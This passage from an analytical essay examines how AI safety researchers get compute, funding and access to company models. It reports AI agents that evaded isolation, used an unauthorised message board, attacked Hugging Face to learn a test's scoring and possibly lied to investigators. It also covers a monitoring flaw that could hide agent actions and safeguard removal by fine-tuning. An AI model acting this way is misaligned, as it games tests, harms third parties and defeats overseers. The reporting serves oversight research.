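Nonprofits also provide some computing. The Center for AI Safety, in the United States, runs a cluster only for safety projects that it has approved. According to its *New Project Approval Form*, the scheduling software gives lower priority to jobs that need many GPUs. This is a sensible way to share a small cluster, but it favours work that academics can already do.

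### Where researchers work

Large clusters are of limited use without engineers who can split a model across many chips and restart training when a chip fails. Besiroglu and colleagues note that universities rarely employ such engineers, because PhD students do much of the research alone or in small teams. Companies can offer these engineers better machines and higher salaries.

Ahmed, Wahed and Thompson found that by 2020 most new North American AI PhDs were joining companies. According to some summaries of the 2026 AI Index, recent graduates have turned back towards academia, but this isn't among the 12 takeaways in Stanford HAI's own summary, *Inside the AI Index* (Lynch, 2026), so the claim is best treated as unconfirmed. Even if it's true, it might only mean that companies hired fewer new PhDs, not that universities became more attractive.

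Lynch reports that the number of AI scholars moving to the United States has dropped 89% since 2017, and 80% in the last year alone. The country still has more AI researchers than any other. But American universities recruit many of their PhD students from abroad and can't match company salaries, so they may find it harder than companies to make up the loss.

Some professors hold joint appointments, keeping a university post while spending part of the week at a company. Their students may gain access to better hardware and learn which problems matter in practice, and the company gets an early look at people it might hire. But the company may have a say over what the professors publish from work done there. Researchers also move between companies. Nicholas Carlini, a specialist in AI security, left Google DeepMind for Anthropic.

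Fellowships offer a shorter route into safety research. MATS fellows spend a few months on a project, and their mentors may work at a frontier company. Anthropic also has its own fellowship programme. A mentor can steer a newcomer away from dead ends and often helps to write the paper. This is probably a big help to people whose universities have no safety researchers. It also gives company staff a good deal of influence over which questions newcomers take up, even when the paper carries a university's name.

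Chen, Wen and Kirchner's paper was a collaboration between university and company researchers. Chen was an Anthropic fellow, Wen was at UC Berkeley and Kirchner worked at Anthropic. Part of the project used an early, unreleased version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, which an academic working alone could not have obtained.

### Automated alignment researchers

The project aimed to replace some of this human work. In August 2026 Chen, Wen and Kirchner reported that AI agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 could find ways to correct ten known failures in small open-weight models with about 2 to 7 billion parameters. The failures included deception, sycophancy, inventing facts, and giving in to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards).

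Five agents worked on each failure in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read the literature, proposed a training method, trained the model for about 30 minutes on one GPU and received a score. It then shared the result with the other agents and tried again.

The score for each test was the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

share closed = (new score − old score) / (perfect score − old score)

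If training raised a model's score from 0.4 to 0.7, the method closed half the gap to a perfect score of 1. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these shares over three to five tests, so a method that left even one test unimproved got zero overall. This made it hard to succeed by exploiting a single test. The team also rejected methods that made the model significantly worse at maths, general knowledge or following instructions. For all ten failures, the top-scoring method also improved results on a further test that the agents never saw.

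For comparison, 28 human researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety proposed 30 ideas for seven of the ten failures. Each had up to eight hours to develop an idea, and the team then trained models with it. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven failures, after 6.4 hours on average.

Chen, Wen and Kirchner do not treat this as a direct comparison between people and agents, with good reason. The humans submitted an idea without seeing how it scored, while the agents could revise theirs repeatedly. The agents' result was also the best of about 150 scored methods, and because scores vary by chance, it is likely to be partly luck. The strongest researchers at frontier companies might also have done better than the 28 who took part. For three of the seven failures, no human idea scored above zero without harming the model's other abilities, so the agents had little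 to beat. On the other four, the agents needed 8.6 hours on average to beat the humans. A fairer contest would give the humans the same GPUs and the same 48 hours.

The team also started 30 runs from the human ideas, and these did no better than 30 runs in which the agents chose their own direction. The agents in both sets of runs began by reading the published literature, so the result doesn't show that human research was useless to them.

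Automation like this could help academics who work on small models. An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, while the team paid its human researchers $150 an hour. Five agents working for 48 hours would cost just under $1,000. About 150 half-hour training runs would take 75 GPU-hours, or less than a day on four similar GPUs, plus time to test the models. Many university groups could afford these costs, and the team has published its code.

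At the frontier, automation seems more likely to widen the gap. In a second experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 worked on the early version of Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. In about 60 hours it tested more than 50 solutions and reached an alignment score of 65%, close to the released model's 72%. The best solution needed only about 2,400 training examples, but to repeat the experiment, outsiders would need the unreleased model and enough hardware to retrain and test it dozens of times.

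If agents can generate ideas easily, progress will depend more on how many ideas a group can test, which favours the groups with the most GPUs. Companies can also use their best agents before anyone else gets them. This is a prediction from one study, and it applies to failures that existing tests can measure. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that much alignment research involves judgements that are hard to check. Automating it could produce work that looks convincing but contains systematic errors that neither people nor agents notice, leaving developers wrongly confident that a model is safe. More GPUs wouldn't solve that problem, and might make it worse if companies produced results faster than independent researchers could check them.

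## Who pays for research

Independent researchers can check a company's safety claims only if someone pays for their time and equipment. The money comes from governments, philanthropists and the AI companies themselves. A funder can influence research by choosing which projects to support, and some funders can read a paper before publication and ask for it to be delayed.

### How the money reaches researchers

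Contracts vary, but the usual arrangements are:

| Route | Who chooses the topic | Can the funder review or delay a paper? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Government grant for basic research | The researcher, within a call for proposals | Rarely |
| Government contract for a particular technology | The agency | Sometimes |
| Philanthropic grant | The researcher, within areas the funder has picked | Rarely |
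| Company gift | The researcher, though the company picks the recipient | No formal right |
| Research agreement with a company | Both, by negotiation | Usually, for a limited time |
| Free software or computing credits | The researcher, within eligible fields | Rarely |
| Consultancy | The company | Usually |

Company gifts and research agreements can look alike in a paper's acknowledgements. When a company makes a gift to a professor's laboratory, it asks for nothing specific in return. The professor can publish anything, but may hope for another gift next year. A research agreement typically gives the company a month or two to read each draft so that it can remove confidential information or apply for a patent. Many universities refuse to let a company suppress the results altogether.

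Consultancy is the hardest funding route to trace because the company usually pays the researcher personally. A consultant may see more of a company's systems than any grant-holder does, but a confidentiality clause can stop them from discussing what they saw.

Some programmes mix public and private funding. Amazon and the NSF jointly sponsored a $20 million programme on fairness in AI, and the UK's Alignment Project combines government, company and philanthropic money.

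### Company funding and citations

In *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact*, Gnewuch and Ruas (2025) measured how often other researchers cite company-funded work. Their sample has 49,811 papers from ten leading AI conferences between 1998 and 2022. They took the funders' names from Scopus, a database that extracts them mainly from acknowledgements, and classed a funder as industry if it was neither public nor nonprofit. "Big Tech" in the title therefore covers any company that funds research. The sample leaves out NeurIPS, which they couldn't match in Scopus.

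Acknowledgements are an imperfect record of funding. Authors sometimes forget to name a funder, and a donated GPU counts the same as a million-dollar grant. Company employees don't usually thank their employer, so some papers written inside companies probably ended up in the unfunded group.

By this measure, companies funded 4% of papers in 2016, 11% in 2020 and 9% in 2022. The citation results were:

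| Funding | Papers | Median citations | Mean citations | h-index | Share with "high citation impact" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Company | 4,801 | 86 | 304 | 570 | 12% |
| Public or nonprofit | 25,190 | 44 | 171 | 893 | 4% |
| None named | 19,820 | 10 | 49 | 380 | 2% |

(The table in the paper gives these counts for the last five years, but they add up to the whole sample, so it isn't clear which period they cover.)

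The 12% is less impressive than it looks. A group's h-index is the largest number *h* such that *h* of its papers have at least *h* citations each. The percentages in the last column match the h-index divided by the number of papers, which puts large groups at a disadvantage. For example, a group with four papers that have 4, 3, 2 and 1 citations has an h-index of 2, or 50% of its papers. If the group had two papers at each of those citation counts, its h-index would rise only to 3, or 38% of its eight papers, although the papers would be no worse.

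The publicly funded group is about five times as large as the company-funded one. As a rough rule, the h-index grows with the square root of the number of papers, so a group that size with the same citation pattern as the company-funded papers would score about 5% instead of 12%. That is close to the 4% that the publicly funded papers scored. The medians aren't affected by group size in this way, and they are still about twice as high for company-funded papers.

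Even the medians don't show that company money causes citations. Companies choose whom to support, and they have good reason to pick professors who are already well known. They also favour popular subjects such as language processing and computer vision, which together account for 58% of the company-funded papers. Some papers are cited often because they introduce a widely used tool, such as PyTorch, Meta's software library for machine learning. Company money may well help by paying for students and GPUs, but the study can't separate that effect from these other factors. A better test would compare researchers who narrowly won a company grant with those who narrowly missed one.

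Gnewuch and Ruas report a correlation of 0.133 between funding type and citations, and conclude that funding type accounts for 13.3% of the variation. The usual calculation squares the correlation, which gives 1.8%. Funding type is therefore a weak predictor of how many citations a particular paper will get.

The study's other two claims are weaker. Company-funded papers cite one another about two percentage points more than the average for all three groups, but the same tendency is stronger among publicly funded and unfunded papers. The claim that company-funded research neglects older work rests on a difference of about three months in the average age of references, which is 4.8 years for company-funded papers and about five years for unfunded papers.

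### The comparison with tobacco

*The Grey Hoodie Project* (Abdalla and Abdalla, 2020) was probably the first systematic argument that company money distorts AI research. It compares technology companies' support for work on AI ethics with the tobacco industry's support for medical research from the 1950s onwards.

Tobacco companies set up a council to pay independent scientists. In 1986 it boasted of more than $130 million in support and nearly 2,600 papers. Much of this research was good, but most of it had nothing to do with the health effects of tobacco. The people who approved the grants, often lawyers, refused proposals that acknowledged smoking was dangerous or nicotine was addictive. The companies then cited the grants in court as proof of social responsibility.

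In AI, Abdalla and Abdalla counted financial ties to 14 companies, including Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. *The paper has been very divisive* (Williams, 2021) reports that they found 58% of the AI ethics faculty they surveyed in North America were looking to these companies for money. The group was small because it included only tenure-track researchers at a few universities. Gnewuch and Ruas cite another figure from Abdalla and Abdalla, that 59% of the articles on AI's ethical and social implications in leading journals had at least one author with financial ties to Big Tech.

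Abdalla and Abdalla also found that all but one of the NeurIPS workshops on ethics from 2015 to 2019 had an organiser who worked, or had recently worked, for one of the 14 companies. The exception, a workshop on financial services, featured heads of AI at big banks.

These figures show how common the ties are but don't show that they changed anyone's conclusions, since a professor can take a company's money and still criticise it. The figures also describe research on AI ethics, which overlaps with safety research but involves a different community and different funders.

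Williams reports that academics at another conference rejected Abdalla and Abdalla's paper as "conspiratorial". This is a little unfair, since Abdalla and Abdalla claim that company money skews research through incentives, whatever the company intends. They say that they can't prove any intention to influence academia. The tobacco companies' motives became known only through documents released in lawsuits, and no comparable documents exist for AI.

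Some readers replied that peer review would catch biased work. Abdalla and Abdalla answer that medicine also had peer review and didn't regard it as a solution. They are right at least about the choice of research topics, because reviewers can't assess studies that were never done for lack of funding.

A better objection to the tobacco analogy is that the two industries want different things from research. Tobacco companies wanted people to doubt that their product was harmful, while AI companies often have commercial reasons to find faults in their models. Abdalla and Abdalla concede that the analogy is imperfect, and say they chose it partly for the negative reaction it provokes. The analogy probably fits some safety questions better than others. A company has good reason to fund work on jailbreaks, which it can use to fix its product, but much less reason to fund a study of whether it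 should be liable for the damage its models do.

Abdalla and Abdalla don't think disclosing conflicts of interest is enough. They favour ending or severely limiting financial ties, as some people propose for medicine. This would be difficult in AI safety, where researchers often need help from the companies whose models they study. Mohamed Abdalla suggested to Williams a milder remedy, in which a central body would manage industry funding for elite universities. He wasn't optimistic, because he expected resistance from the many senior computer scientists with close ties to the industry.

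### Dependence on one philanthropic funder

Philanthropy avoids the commercial conflict, but one organisation gets most of the credit given to philanthropic funders in AI safety papers. Open Philanthropy, an American grant-maker that renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025, gets most of its money from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. In the 2026 tracker of safety papers at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, 120 papers credited Open Philanthropy in their acknowledgements. The next most credited philanthropic funders were the Long-Term Future Fund, with 10 papers, and the Future of Life Institute, with eight.

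The 120 papers are about 5% of the roughly 2,300 whose text the tracker's team could search, so most of the safety research at these conferences seems to receive no direct support from Open Philanthropy. The true figure is higher, since the search covered only the first part of the acknowledgements. Open Philanthropy has also supported the MATS fellowship programme, and a fellow might thank MATS without naming the donor behind it. Nonprofits that specialise in safety probably depend on Open Philanthropy much more than universities do, since universities also have teaching income and government grants.

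A dominant funder can influence which topics researchers choose without instructing anyone. In 2025 Open Philanthropy invited proposals in 21 areas of technical safety research, with about $40 million to spend. A researcher with two good ideas, only one of them in a listed area, would naturally develop that one. If there were five funders of similar size, the other idea might appeal to one of them. When one funder dominates, its staff's blind spots can become gaps in the field, and researchers may hesitate to criticise its view of which risks matter most.

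*Studying People to Study AI* (Bo, Aoyagui et al., 2026) cites scholars who argue that AI safety's ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources, have made the field ideologically uniform and shut out people with other views. Open Philanthropy has close links to that movement.

However, a funder with no product to sell can support work that companies and government agencies consider too speculative. Without Open Philanthropy, the field might have been smaller and no more varied. The tracker can't show whether this is true because it doesn't include proposals that funders rejected.

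The collapse of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX in November 2022 showed the risk of losing a major funder. FTX's charitable Future Fund, which had supported AI safety, collapsed too, and some researchers lost money they had already been promised.

Research with human participants, such as experiments on whether people become emotionally reliant on a chatbot, seems to be hard to fund. Bo and colleagues surveyed 93 researchers in AI safety and ethics and interviewed 17 of them about this kind of research. The main obstacles were lack of time, funding and access to participants. Most of the researchers came through a single conference, so the sample may not be typical. Still, an experiment that follows hundreds of people for months costs far more than running a set of test questions on a model, and free computing doesn't cover payments to participants.

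### Company grants for safety research

AI companies also give grants specifically for safety. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, announced its AI Safety Fund in October 2023. The four companies and several philanthropic donors provided more than $10 million in initial funding. The fund calls for proposals on topics it chooses, such as biosecurity, cybersecurity and AI agents.

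Pooling the money makes it harder for any one company to reward a friendly professor or punish a critic. It doesn't help with questions that all the companies would rather avoid, such as how strictly governments should regulate them.

In December 2023 OpenAI offered $10 million in grants, partly funded by the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, for research on controlling AI systems more capable than people. Grants ranged from $100,000 to $2 million, enough to pay staff for a year or more. OpenAI listed the research directions that interested it, including interpretability and ways for weaker systems to supervise stronger ones. Such grants can bring new people into safety research, but they also let a company decide which safety problems are worth solving.

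### OpenAI's free access for academics

OpenAI's largest offer to academics is software. In July 2026 it announced free access to its best models for 100,000 researchers through 2027 (*Accelerating scientific discovery with ChatGPT for Academic Researchers*, 2026). By 10 August it had more than 13,000 applications, which could fill up to 65,000 places, and it decided to allocate the first 10,000 places by lottery. In November, OpenAI's *Broadening access to AI for scientists* raised the target to 200,000 researchers but offered new recipients a discounted subscription rather than free access.

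| | July 2026 | November 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Level of access | Similar to ChatGPT Pro | ChatGPT Plus |
| People per award | Up to 5 | Up to 3 |
| Value of a full award for a year | $12,000 | about $720 |
| Selection | Lottery for the first 10,000 places | First come, first served |

The values assume $200 a month for Pro and $20 for Plus, its long-standing American price. The expansion doubled the number of people but cut the value of a new award by about 94%. Researchers with earlier awards keep their original terms.

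OpenAI's offer of free ChatGPT access to academics is part of a commitment to spend more than $250 million on outside science through 2027, according to Axios' *OpenAI offers 100,000 academics free ChatGPT access* (2026). This is about 25 times the AI Safety Fund's initial funding, but the two sums aren't really comparable. A year of ChatGPT Pro for 100,000 people would be worth $240 million at list price, but may cost OpenAI much less to provide. Laboratories also can't use subscriptions to pay salaries, as they can with cash grants.

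OpenAI says it doesn't want to decide which scientific problems deserve attention, and the programme's terms largely support this. *ChatGPT for Academic Researchers*, the programme's help page, asks for recent publications in an eligible field and sets out no right for OpenAI to review papers. Selecting applicants by lottery or queue also gives OpenAI little opportunity to favour people it knows. However, the list of eligible fields includes computer science but omits psychology, law and philosophy, all of which contribute to research on AI's effects on people.

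The help page also says OpenAI may study how participants use ChatGPT and combine that information with public data. It will publish any findings only in aggregate and, by default, won't train models on what participants share. The usage data gives OpenAI a detailed picture of how scientists work, which could help it design products to sell them later.

IBTimes UK's *OpenAI's Free AI for 100,000 Scientists Is a Quiet Land Grab* cites unnamed analysts who object that the programme will make researchers dependent on one company, but it gives no evidence that this has happened. Researchers who use ChatGPT could also switch fairly easily, since rival chatbots can do most of the same jobs. Dependence would be more serious for a team that built its whole method around one model, because OpenAI could change or withdraw that model before anyone repeated the work.

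The more immediate problem for safety researchers is that the programme helps people use AI more than study it. Axios notes that AI researchers have asked for model weights and training data, which the programme doesn't provide. It doesn't include API credits either, according to The New Indian Express' *OpenAI announces free ChatGPT access for academic researchers*. An API lets software send a model thousands of prompts automatically, as many safety tests require. OpenAI gives API credits to qualifying projects through a separate scheme, the Researcher Access Program. A safety researcher could use the free subscription to write code or review the literature, but would need that scheme or a grant from someone else to run a large test on the same model.

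## Access to company models and data

Money and GPUs are of little use to safety researchers who can't access the model they want to study. Anyone can ask a commercial chatbot questions, but the company controls the model's weights, training data, usage records and internal monitoring tools. Outsiders get access through public products, company programmes or negotiated agreements, and the company can usually refuse it.

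### Levels of access

| Access | A question researchers can answer | A question that stays closed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Public chat or API | Does the model give dangerous advice if a user rephrases the request? | Does it behave well only because it has recognised a test? |
| Fine-tuning | Can a little extra training remove its safeguards? | What changed inside the model? |
| Downloadable weights | Which internal pattern makes it refuse a request? | Which training texts produced that pattern? |
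| Training data and checkpoints | When in training did a behaviour appear, and after which data? | How often does the behaviour harm real users? |
| Logs of real use | How often do people in distress get harmful advice? | Do unreleased models try to get round the company's controls? |
| Work inside the company | Does the company's monitoring catch agents that misbehave? | Anything the company has ruled out of scope |

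Researchers don't always gain these levels of access in order. Someone who downloads a small open model has its weights without seeing any logs, while a team inside a company may read training records but never handle the weights.

Testing through a chat window or an API is cheap, but the developer can change the model during an experiment. The developer often hides the raw chain of thought, which is the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. It can also read the researcher's prompts, and could train its next model to pass the same test. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes a Google pilot designed to prevent this by hiding an evaluator's prompts from Google. Google's staff expect the method to matter most for cybersecurity tests and tests by governments.

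Some companies let customers fine-tune a model, which means training it further on their own examples. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023), Qi, Zeng and colleagues removed the safeguards from OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo by fine-tuning it on ten harmful examples, for less than 20 cents. The training ran on OpenAI's servers, so the researchers couldn't look inside the model to see what had changed.

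Researchers who download a model's weights can examine its internals, and no company can shut down their experiments. But the closed models that most people use may work differently from the open ones. To trace a behaviour to its source, researchers also need the training data and checkpoints.

Even with a fully open model, researchers can learn little about what happens when millions of people use a chatbot. The public collections of chats are small or unusual. WildChat, for example, contains about a million conversations from people who got free access to ChatGPT in return for letting researchers publish their chats, and who may have avoided private subjects. Companies have far better records. Anthropic built a tool called Clio to find patterns in conversations while protecting users' privacy, but Strauss and colleagues point out that it covered only conversations in Anthropic's own app,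 not businesses' use of Claude through the API.

Customer logs still don't show what a company does with its own models before release. GovAI, an AI policy research organisation, gives this as the main argument for letting outsiders work inside companies. In GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (September 2026), Charnock, Williams and colleagues recommend first assessing how a company monitors its agents, what its security controls let those agents do, and whether its models are aligned. They want continuous assessment, with detailed public reports at least every quarter.

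### Terms of service and account bans

Safety tests can violate a company's terms of service even when they need only a public chatbot. These terms generally forbid users to seek harmful output or bypass safeguards, and researchers who want to check the safeguards may have to do both. Automated filters can't easily distinguish researchers from criminals, so researchers may lose their accounts in the middle of a study. Midjourney banned Reid Southen, a film concept artist, after he showed that its image generator would reproduce scenes from well-known films.

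Researchers also worry about lawsuits. In the United States, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act prohibits access to a computer without authorisation, and section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act prohibits breaking digital locks on copyrighted works. It's unclear how far either law applies to someone who uses prompts to get around a chatbot's safeguards. In 2022 the Justice Department told prosecutors not to charge good-faith security researchers under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. Companies can still sue, and a test for bias or bad medical advice may not count as security research. In October 2024 the US Copyright Office turned down a request to exempt research on AI's trustworthiness from section 1201, partly because the researchers' main problem was the companies' control over accounts, which an exemption wouldn't have changed.

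In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues asked companies for two promises. Under a legal safe harbour, a company would not sue researchers who acted in good faith and followed its rules for disclosing flaws. Under a technical safe harbour, it would not ban them. Longpre and colleagues suggested letting universities or another trusted body approve people in advance, or setting up an appeals process for suspended accounts, because companies can't vet everyone who claims to be a researcher. They didn't think companies' own researcher programmes were enough, since a company can choose whom to admit.

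Criminals might pose as researchers. The promise not to sue researchers wouldn't help them much, because a company could still sue anyone who used a model to do harm. Protecting accounts from suspension is riskier. Approving researchers in advance would reduce that risk, but it would also favour people with university posts over those without, such as Southen.

*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) is about how to report flaws in language models. Software security has standard ways to report a bug and organisations that pass reports between companies. But someone who finds a flaw in a language model may have nobody to tell, or may tell only one of several affected companies. Longpre and colleagues proposed a standard report with details such as the model's version and how to reproduce the flaw. They also wanted companies to accept reports about all kinds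 of flaws, not just security bugs, and a central body to pass each report to every company it concerned.

Companies have taken up parts of both proposals. Around the time of the 2024 paper, OpenAI widened its promise to security researchers so that it also covered academic research on model safety. Anthropic and OpenAI have offered to pay for universal jailbreaks, which unlock answers to many dangerous questions at once. These schemes bring in new testers, but the company decides which flaws it will pay for, and OpenAI's 2025 bounty for jailbreaks on biological questions required testers to sign a confidentiality agreement. In January 2026 HackerOne, which runs bounty schemes for many companies, published a standard safe-harbour promise for AI research that its customers can adopt.

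The firmest commitment is in the European Union's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, from July 2025. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI signed it, and Meta refused. Companies that sign the code's safety chapter agree to give some independent evaluators free access to their most capable models. They also agree not to retaliate against these evaluators for testing or publishing, and not to delay publication by more than 30 business days except in unusual cases. The evaluators must meet conditions, such as leaving users' private data alone. Because the code mainly protects evaluators whom a company has accepted, uninvited researchers still take a risk.

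### A proposal for sharing usage records

A safe harbour protects researchers but doesn't give them anything new to study. Strauss and colleagues want companies to share records of how people use their models, much as financial firms have to disclose data on their trades. For high-risk uses, a company would provide three kinds of data:

- event logs, with random noise to protect users' privacy
- traces, which record the steps a system took to produce an answer
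- a file on each model with its version, training methods and known limitations

A researcher with all three could link a failure in real use to a particular change in the model. Verified academics would get samples of limited size. Accredited auditors would see more, under confidentiality agreements, and regulators could demand whatever data they needed. Strauss and colleagues expect companies to provide this data with little effort, since they already log most of it to keep their products running. Companies probably do log most of it, but making the data safe to share would be much harder.

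Privacy is the most serious objection. People tell chatbots about their illnesses and their marriages, and removing names doesn't reliably hide who they are. In 2006 AOL released about 20 million search queries with numbers in place of names, and reporters soon identified one woman from her searches. Strauss and colleagues would use differential privacy, which adds enough noise that the results look almost the same with or without any one person's records. Formally, a procedure *M* is ε-differentially private if, for any two datasets *D* and *D′* that differ only in one person's records, and any set of results *S*,

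Pr[*M*(*D*) ∈ *S*] ≤ exp(ε) × Pr[*M*(*D′*) ∈ *S*]

A small ε gives strong privacy but requires a lot of noise. Suppose a researcher asks how many users received dangerous medical advice last month. A standard method adds noise with an average size of 1/ε to the count, so with ε = 0.1 the answer would typically be off by about 10. That hardly matters if the true number is 5,000, but it makes a count of five useless. Adding noise also does little to help a researcher who needs to read a conversation to judge whether a chatbot manipulated someone. The method therefore works better for common harms than for the rare, severe ones that many safety researchers worry about.

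Companies also have reason to fear that their logs will be used against them in court. In the copyright case that The New York Times and other publishers brought against OpenAI, a judge ordered the company to hand over 20 million anonymised ChatGPT conversations. Strauss and colleagues propose protecting companies that share data, and cite the rules for American banks, which must report suspicious transactions to the government but are protected from civil suits over reports made in good faith. But those reports stay secret, whereas researchers want to publish. A broad exemption could also leave injured users with no remedy. It might be better to stop claimants from using the researchers' copy of the data, but let them seek the original records through the courts.

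Usage records also contain trade secrets, some of which belong to customers. A rival could learn which features people pay for, and a law firm's prompts might reveal a client's plans. Confidentiality agreements reduce this risk but limit what auditors can publish. The EU's Digital Services Act lets approved researchers request data from the largest online platforms and search engines, which suggests that lawmakers, rather than each company, can settle at least some of these disputes.

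### The investigation of the Hugging Face attack

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, a website where developers share models and datasets. The agents were supposed to be working on ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill. OpenAI then let three outsiders investigate: Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra from METR, and Ryan Greenblatt from Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies AI safety. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), they reported that about 1,200 agents had communicated through an unauthorised message board, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another. About 700 joined the attack, mainly to find out how the test's scoring worked.

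The investigators spent six days at OpenAI over three visits.

| | What they could see | What they could not see |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Messages | More than 70,000 messages and files from the main board | Some communication through other channels |
| Transcripts | About 1,300, with raw chains of thought | The agents' later attack on OpenAI's own infrastructure |
| Models | GPT-5.6 Sol, with its cyber safeguards off | The internal model behind most of the activity, which OpenAI said it had deactivated and encrypted |
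| Company data | Datasets that OpenAI supplied, some on request | OpenAI's infrastructure itself |
| Staff | Nine researchers | |
| Topics | Seven agreed questions, one of them OpenAI's | How training produced the behaviour, whether it was part of a wider pattern, and how well OpenAI's safeguards worked |

On their first two visits, the investigators had only about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. Someone who stopped after the first visit would have had no good way of knowing how much was missing. The investigators reported that the set was incomplete, and OpenAI invited them back to study 1,196 transcripts selected by a simple search for use of the message board. They significantly expanded and revised their report based on the new material. They estimated that the transcripts they ended up with covered slightly over 90% of the agents' activity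 on the board.

Many transcripts were millions of tokens long, so Wijk and colleagues had to delegate most of the reading to AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the incident. They found mistakes in the agents' work and couldn't rule out that the model had lied to them. The analysis also used about $400,000 of API credits, which OpenAI provided free and few university groups could have paid for.

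METR took no payment, but OpenAI could redact anything that wasn't already public. OpenAI limited direct quotations from the agents' chains of thought to 30, compared with more than 100 in the private report, and the investigators paraphrased some of the others. They said OpenAI had, except where noted, removed nothing else important to their conclusions.

They also admitted that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in the future, and that this affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions. They stand by their conclusions, but anyone who depends on a company for the next invitation will face the same pressure, and investigators are rarely so open about it.

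According to The Decoder, METR had asked for outside experts to be able to run the models involved in such incidents and analyse their training data. But in this case the investigators couldn't run the most important model, and its training was out of scope.

### OpenAI's embedded assessors

An embedded assessor is an outside organisation that works inside a company with its internal models, data and staff. METR and Redwood each embedded a researcher at OpenAI from 21 July to 11 August 2026 to examine how the company monitors its agents. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that they found several flaws, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions. A tester with only the public API could hardly have found that flaw.

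OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a summary. The researchers couldn't reveal what OpenAI had redacted from it. OpenAI says it has fixed all the flaws that affected its working safeguards, but METR and Redwood haven't checked this. CNA says companies worry about assessors taking secrets to rivals, which helps explain why the two researchers had escorts and used devices that never left the building.

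In September Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access", after Anthropic made a similar pledge. On 16 November OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* notes that OpenAI linked its agreements with them to its commitments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement between the US government and AI companies.

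| Assessor | What it will study | Materials |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Apollo Research | Whether models secretly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Selected models and checkpoints, training data, test results, monitoring records |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards | Checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from that run |
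| Transluce | How good OpenAI's alignment tests are, and what they miss | A handful of models, raw chains of thought, selected tests, past transcripts, safety documents |
| Goodfire | The internal computations of models during training | Internal models and systems |

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says that six Apollo staff will work at OpenAI for four months. Apollo plans to publish two reports. OpenAI can ask Apollo to redact confidential information, but not to redact a finding just because it is unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* adds that OpenAI can withhold material for reasons of security, intellectual property or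 technical difficulty.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the terms of a six-week pilot starting in early December. OpenAI approves the staff, decides on each request for further access, and can ask for redactions. Transluce will report which requests it made and which OpenAI refused. Transluce can take disputes to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will also receive the full findings.

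The most serious restriction is that Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. The main model in the Hugging Face attack was an internal one. If Transluce found that a similar model was dangerous, the committee would learn of the danger but the public would not.

Transluce isn't accepting payment, though OpenAI will cover computing, devices and office space. METR also refuses payment for such work as a standard policy, but accepts free API credits. Goodfire's role is less clearly independent because its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, though it will publish some. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger Zvi thinks this looks a lot like contract work. He also objects that none of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices.

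Other critics focus on Altman's promise. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, complained that assessors can't read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two of the four seem able to talk to employees. Tomek Korbak, who was OpenAI's technical contact for the Hugging Face investigators before it fired him, called the announcement a retreat from the promise. OpenAI replied that embedded assessment has no agreed standards yet, that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors, and that they can ask to speak to staff who aren't on the approved list.

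Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) argues that an independent investigation wouldn't give OpenAI the final say over so much of it. The magazine discloses that its parent organisation is suing OpenAI. The critics are right that this isn't employee-like access, as Transluce itself says. But the publication terms are better than those in the summer pilot, because Apollo and Transluce can tell readers when OpenAI's restrictions have weakened their conclusions.

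Apollo may already have used that right. *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (EconoTimes, 4 December 2026) quoted Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, as saying that OpenAI treated the assignment as covering "one part of one model's training". If that's accurate, Apollo will struggle to answer its questions about how models behave in internal use.

None of the four is a university, and the terms would suit few academics. Professors would have to leave their teaching and students for weeks or months. Many universities refuse contracts that let a company suppress results, as OpenAI can for its internal models. A PhD student also can't base a thesis on findings that must stay secret. A university could lend staff to a specialist group like Apollo instead. Otherwise, academics will see little of this work beyond the redacted reports.

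### The dispute over British access

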